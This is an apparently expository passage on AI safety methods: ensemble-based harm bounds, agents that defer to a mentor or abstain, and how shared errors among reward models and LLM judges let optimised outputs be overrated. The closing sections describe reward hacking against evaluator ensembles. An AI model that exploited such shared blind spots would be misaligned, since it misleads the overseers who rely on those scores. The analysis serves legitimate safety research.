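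In the linear case, an ensemble could replace the confidence ellipsoid. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* proves that, with widened noise and enough members, in every direction some members lie beyond the ellipsoid's edge. If the members model harm instead of reward, then for any action at least one member predicts at least the true harm. An agent that acts only if every member predicts acceptable harm would therefore be safe with high probability. This is an inference from the proof, not a published result. It is consistent with the figure of 299 members, because that figure assumes draws from the exact posterior, whereas widening the noise makes otherwise rare errors common. The rule would also be extremely cautious. With the theorem's noise scale of 40, the highest prediction among thousands of members would typically exceed the estimate by more than 100 times β_t w_t(x).

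### Planning for the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that needs no formal description of the harm to avoid. It has a countable set of models of the world and a mentor who can act in its place. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the world-models by posterior probability and keeps the most likely ones until their total probability exceeds β.
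2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from the posterior, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world.
4. It lets the mentor act if this value exceeds the worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the worst-case value is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

Thompson sampling decides only when the agent asks for help, and the worst case decides what it does on its own.

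The safety guarantee concerns any event E that has never happened. The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)).

Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world μ. The proof compares μ with a twin world that is identical until E happens and gives no reward afterwards, and c_E is the ratio of the twin's prior probability to that of μ. Until E happens, no data can distinguish the two worlds, so the ratio stays the same. If β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps the twin among its models. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or defers to the mentor.

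β may have to be very close to 1. If w(μ) is one in a million and c_E is one in a thousand, keeping the bound below 1% requires β to be at least 1 − 10⁻¹¹. Letting the mentor act alone at first can help by giving the agent a better-informed prior. If that raises w(μ) to one half, β = 0.999995 is enough. An ensemble of independent draws would be a poor substitute for the ranked list, because it would need about three billion members to have at least a 95% chance of including a twin world whose probability is 10⁻⁹.

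In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no finite-time bounds on performance. They assume that the agent's candidate models include correct models of the world and the mentor, and that the event is simple enough for the agent's models to detect. The method is intractable except with very simple sets of models, and the guarantee doesn't cover harm that the mentor causes.

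### Asking for help or doing nothing

The agent in the 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues doesn't need a posterior. It uses a standard algorithm to learn to imitate a mentor, giving less weight to candidate policies that have made mistakes. Before taking the action its policy selects, it looks for a similar past input on which the mentor took that action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor. This requires "local generalization", meaning that an action the mentor chose for one input is almost as safe for similar inputs.

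The mentor's policy must also be simple enough to learn. If it isn't, an agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds has a worst-case chance of catastrophe that approaches 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. For example, a million rounds might have inputs that fall into 10,000 regions, each with its own correct action. An agent that has asked about very few regions has to guess in the rest and is wrong about half the time. In the paper's construction, a wrong action carries an average risk of about one in 40,000, so half a million wrong actions leave only about a 0.0004% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

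For learnable policies over T rounds with n input dimensions, the agent's probability of catastrophe exceeds the mentor's by at most order T^{−1/(2n+1)}, and the number of questions it asks is of order T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million rounds with n = 1 give an extra risk of at most 1% and 100,000 questions. With n = 10, the bound on extra risk is 52% and the agent asks in 72% of rounds. The guarantee is therefore useful only if a few features describe how similar two situations are. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the approach to environments with infinitely many states and irreversible actions, and keeps both regret and the number of questions sublinear.

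An agent could instead ask for help whenever its ensemble members disagree about harm. But for the 1% hazard, about 90% of ten-member ensembles again contain no member that predicts the harm, so the agent would not ask. Disagreement may work better as a sign that a situation is unfamiliar, because random priors keep the members' predictions different where the agent has no data, even if none of them predicts harm.

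An agent without a mentor may still have the option of doing nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or act, for a reward that is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The agent knows that acting is beneficial in one familiar situation and that similar situations have similar rewards. It acts only in a trusted region around that situation, and stops acting wherever the evidence shows that acting is harmful.

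This gives sublinear regret if the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, although the bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If every input is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, because the agent can't safely find out whether acting would help. The guarantee also requires abstaining to be safe, which is plausible for a program that recommends trades but not for a car in the middle of a motorway.

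### Errors that every member shares

Worst-case choice and disagreement both rely on at least one ensemble member being right about the hazard. Reward models for language models show how that can fail. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times on human preferences. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the tasks.

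Ensembles of five reward models were more robust than single models, especially if the members had different pretraining seeds. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble worked less well than taking the mean or median, or subtracting the standard deviation from the mean. None of these methods removed the errors that all members shared, since if every member overrates a response by 1, the lowest score also overrates it by 1. Models trained to write factual summaries still wrote ones that were too short, and models trained for summary quality still wrote ones that were too long.

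Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this by splitting each member's error into a shared part c and an independent part u. With J members,

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

Suppose Var(c) is 0.4 and Var(u) is 0.6. Increasing the ensemble from 5 to 100 members lowers the variance of the average error only from 0.52 to 0.41. Doubling Var(c) would not change the disagreement among members. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) likewise proves that, if the members share a bias, training on ever larger ensembles leads to the policy that is best under the biased average reward.

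Searching for high scores makes the problem worse. For Gaussian errors with variance v, Afrin and Shihab show that the ensemble overrates the best-scoring of K responses by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any constant offset. In the example above, with five members, this bound is 1.7 for 16 responses and 2.7 for 1,000. With 100 members, the bound for 1,000 responses is still 2.4.

Using models from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers when they judged pairs of responses, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds higher correlations among more accurate models and among those from the same developer. Afrin and Shihab calculate the effective size of an ensemble of J members with correlation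 ρ as J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ). At ρ = 0.42, six judges are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and adding more judges cannot raise that above 2.4. The formula measures the benefit of averaging, not the chance that every judge misses the same hazard.

If the ensemble members are correlated, 299 may not be enough. As a simple model, suppose that with probability 10% all members are copies of a single posterior draw, and that otherwise they are independent. The probability that they all miss the 1% hazard is then at least 0.1 × 0.99, or 9.9%, so no ensemble size brings it below 5%.

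The members' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all members share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Detecting a shared error requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions. If that measure is noisy, its noise is indistinguishable from a shared error, but a second outside measure with independent errors makes it possible to separate them. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining an exact automatic check with a separate judge, since two closely related language models may make the same mistakes.
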